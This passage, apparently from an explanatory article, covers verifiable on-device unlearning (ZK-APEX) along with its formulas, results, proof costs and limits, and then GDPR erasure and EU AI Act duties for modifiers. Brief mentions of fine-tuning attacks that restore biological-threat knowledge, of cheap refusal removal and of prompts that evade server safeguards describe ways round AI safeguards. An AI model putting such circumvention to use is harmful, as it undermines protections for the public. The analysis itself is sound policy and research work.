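The score for each weight in step 2 is

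$$S_i=-g_i\theta_i+\tfrac{1}{2}c_i\theta_i^2$$

where θᵢ is the weight, gᵢ is its gradient on the forget set and cᵢ measures how quickly that gradient changes. The device calculates its change in step 3 with

$$\delta w=-C^{-1}E\,(E^{\top}C^{-1}E)^{-1}\,w_M$$

Here w_M contains the current values of the weights on the mask, and E is a matrix that picks out their positions.

An example with two weights shows what the second formula does. Suppose they are 0.4 and 0.6, the mask lists only the first, and

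$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The formula gives a change of (−0.4, 0.2), so the weights become 0 and 0.8. The increase in the second weight partly compensates for removing the first. The estimated increase in error on the user's data is ½δwᵀCδw = 0.12. It would be 0.16 if the second weight had not changed.

The proof only has to show that the new weights equal the old ones plus the change, that every weight on the mask is now zero, and that C multiplied by the change is zero for every weight outside the mask. In the example, that product is (−0.6, 0), so the last condition holds. These checks need only additions and multiplications, and the proof doesn't have to repeat the search for the best adjustment, so it takes comparatively little computation.

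For a real model, C would be far too large to store, so Maheri and colleagues divide it into small blocks and ignore how weights in different blocks affect each other.

### How well it worked

Maheri and colleagues tested the method on ViT-B/16, a model that classifies images, and on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. They personalised the image model with sketches and selected 33,600 of its original training photographs for it to forget. They trained the language model on several programming languages, personalised it with Rust code, and selected some of its Scala training code for it to forget. The scores below are percentages of correct answers for the image model and of correctly predicted tokens for the language model.

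| Version | Image model, forget set | Image model, personal data | Language model, forget set | Language model, personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89.5 | 81.0 | 65.3 | 77.4 |
| Mask only | 50.2 | 74.3 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Mask and compensation | 50.2 | 80.9 | 61.8 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 50.1 | 81.0 | 61.5 | 77.3 |

The mask lowered the image model's personal accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, and the compensation restored 6.6 of them, or about 99 percent. In the language model, the compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost personal accuracy.

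An earlier version of the method, described in Maheri, Davidson and Haddadi's *Poster: Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025), did less well on images. After birds were removed from an image model, it restored about 71 percent of the lost personal accuracy. The model still recognised birds 59.5 percent of the time, down from 93.7 percent.

The forgetting results for the newer version are harder to interpret. Maheri and colleagues say they normally chose the forget set at random. A model retrained on the remaining 97 percent of the photographs should usually still recognise most of the missing ones, because it has seen many similar pictures. Its accuracy of only 50.1 percent on them is therefore surprising. The membership inference result adds little, because the test could barely identify the training photographs even before unlearning, with an AUC of 54 percent.

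The language model's scores were close to those of the retrained version. But the main tests don't include reworded prompts, further training or 4-bit compression, any of which could bring the knowledge back.

### The cost of a proof

For the image model, creating the proof took about two hours and used less than 0.7 GB of memory. The proof was about 400 MB, and the provider needed 10 minutes to check it. Proving the mask alone took 1.5 hours, so the compensation added only about half an hour.

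Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving one pass of gradient ascent would take 4.9 million hours, or about 560 years. They calculated this from small parts of the computation because nobody could run all of it.

The two-hour figure comes from a server with 32 virtual processors. On an iPhone 14 Pro Max, the team measured only one of the image model's twelve layers at a time. With the same share of weights removed, a layer apparently took 1.12 hours, although the table gives no units. At that speed, the phone would take about 13 hours to process all twelve layers one after another.

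Language models on phones are also much larger than the models in these tests. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights. If server time and proof size grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 3-billion-weight model would need about 70 hours on the server and a 14 GB proof.

The amount of data the provider must receive and check grows with the number of users. If 140 million devices, the number Google gives for Gemini Nano, each sent a 400 MB proof, the provider would receive 56 million GB. Checking every proof within 30 days would keep about 32,000 verifiers running continuously. Combining many deletion requests into one mask reduces how often devices must send proofs. The provider could also request proofs from a random sample of devices to estimate how many owners comply, but this would not identify everyone who doesn't.

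ZK-APEX is for cases where each device has changed its own weights and the owner wants to keep those changes. Many built-in models don't need it. If the base weights are the same on every phone, the provider can send everyone a corrected model.

### What the proof doesn't cover

A valid proof certifies only that the device followed the procedure. If the provider chooses a poor mask, every device can apply it perfectly and still give Lind's address. The provider has to test separately whether the model has forgotten the information, but it can't retrain or query a personalised model that stays on someone else's phone.

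The user may also keep the old weights, and Maheri and colleagues leave secure deletion out of scope. They propose that the provider require the device to use the certified weights for every later answer or update. The provider would need a way to enforce this, such as a new proof each time or protected hardware. Otherwise, the user can prove that she changed the model and keep using the old copy offline.

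The method also assumes that the first commitment describes the model the user actually runs. If nobody checks this, she can commit to a spare copy, run the unlearning on that copy and send a valid proof. Maheri and colleagues suggest a separate proof that the device personalised the model correctly, which would require more computation.

Similarly, the listed checks establish that the device used the matrix C it had committed to, but not that it calculated C honestly from the user's data. The device commits to C before it sees the mask, which makes it harder for a dishonest user to design a matrix that protects the unwanted knowledge.

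The mask creates a privacy risk because it depends on the data that the provider wants to remove. Someone with the original model might be able to infer something about that data from the list of weights. Maheri and colleagues suggest adding random noise when choosing the mask as a possible defence, but leave this for future work.

ZK-APEX is therefore most useful when users cooperate and the provider needs a record that their devices ran the update. It can't show that a determined user no longer has the information.

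### Who must act on an erasure request

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. The duty falls on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

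If a phone's built-in model gives out Lind's address, she should usually send her request to the company that trained the model. The phone's owner has no duty to act, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. If the company has to erase the address, it can send a corrected model to every phone that still accepts updates.

Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether a model's weights count as personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can make requests about a system's inputs and outputs but not about the model. In Opinion 28/2024 that December, the European Data Protection Board said instead that regulators must judge each model separately, and that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant.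 The Board represents data protection authorities across the EU, so its view has more authority.

Under the Board's approach, a model that readily outputs Lind's real address would be hard to call anonymous. An output filter would hide the address from most people but leave it in the weights. The GDPR doesn't mention unlearning or specify how thoroughly a controller must change a model, so the company would have to justify its choice of method.

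Open weights make an erasure request harder to carry out. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a controller that has made personal data public and must erase it must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers using the data. Article 19 also requires it to notify those to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The provider could withdraw the old version, publish a corrected one and contact the companies it knows use the model. A company that runs its own copy may then have to act on that copy, but a private person who runs one at home generally doesn't.

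The translator can't rely on the exception for private use, because she trained her adapter on business emails. She has the only copies, so nobody else can carry out her client's request. She may need to keep some messages for tax records or a legal dispute, but that doesn't give her an obvious reason to keep an adapter trained on them.

### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

Under the EU AI Act, companies that put general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the European market must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also write technical documentation, although open-source models are partly exempt.

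Someone who modifies such a model can become a provider in the legal sense. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²), or a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding law, and the Commission can change the figures.

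A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By this estimate, training the translator's adapter and attacking a filtered model both take far less computation than the threshold.

| Modification | Operations | Compared with 3.3 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| The translator's adapter: 3 billion weights, 1.5 million tokens | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | About 1.2 million times less |
| O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack: 6.9 billion weights, 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | About 2,600 times less |

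The attack in the second row was an attempt to restore knowledge about biological threats, and removing refusals usually takes even less computation. The threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger. It does identify modifiers who have done enough training to have something substantial to document, and it exempts thousands of small developers from duties meant for large companies. A modifier who exceeds it has to document only the modification, unless the model poses systemic risk.

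The duties also depend on what the person does with the model. A novelist who changes a private copy doesn't put anything on the market. A free upload can count as putting a model on the market, but only if it is part of a commercial activity, so many hobbyists may fall outside these rules whatever they change.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, don't depend on the amount of computation used. Once these rules apply, a company that adapts a general chatbot to screen applicants will take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, even if it doesn't change the model's weights. Other laws apply regardless of both sets of rules. In many countries, for example, it is a crime to make sexual images of children with a modified generator, however little training the adapter took.

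### Control under each kind of access

What a provider can do depends mainly on how people get the model. In this table, "discouraged" means the provider can make something harder or attach legal consequences to it, but can't reliably stop it.

| Access | Can be prevented | Can be detected | Can only be discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights that anyone can download | Nothing, once someone has the file | Modified copies that people publish | Retraining, removing refusals, keeping old versions and private misuse |
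| A built-in model that the provider manages | Casual editing, unapproved adapters, and use of the old version by apps on devices that accept updates | Altered system software, if the device supports attestation | Extraction of the weights by a skilled owner, and refusal to install updates |
| A model that runs only on the provider's server | Direct changes to the weights by users, and use of a version that the provider has withdrawn | Many harmful requests, if the provider monitors use | Prompts that get around the safeguards, and misuse of answers after they leave the server |
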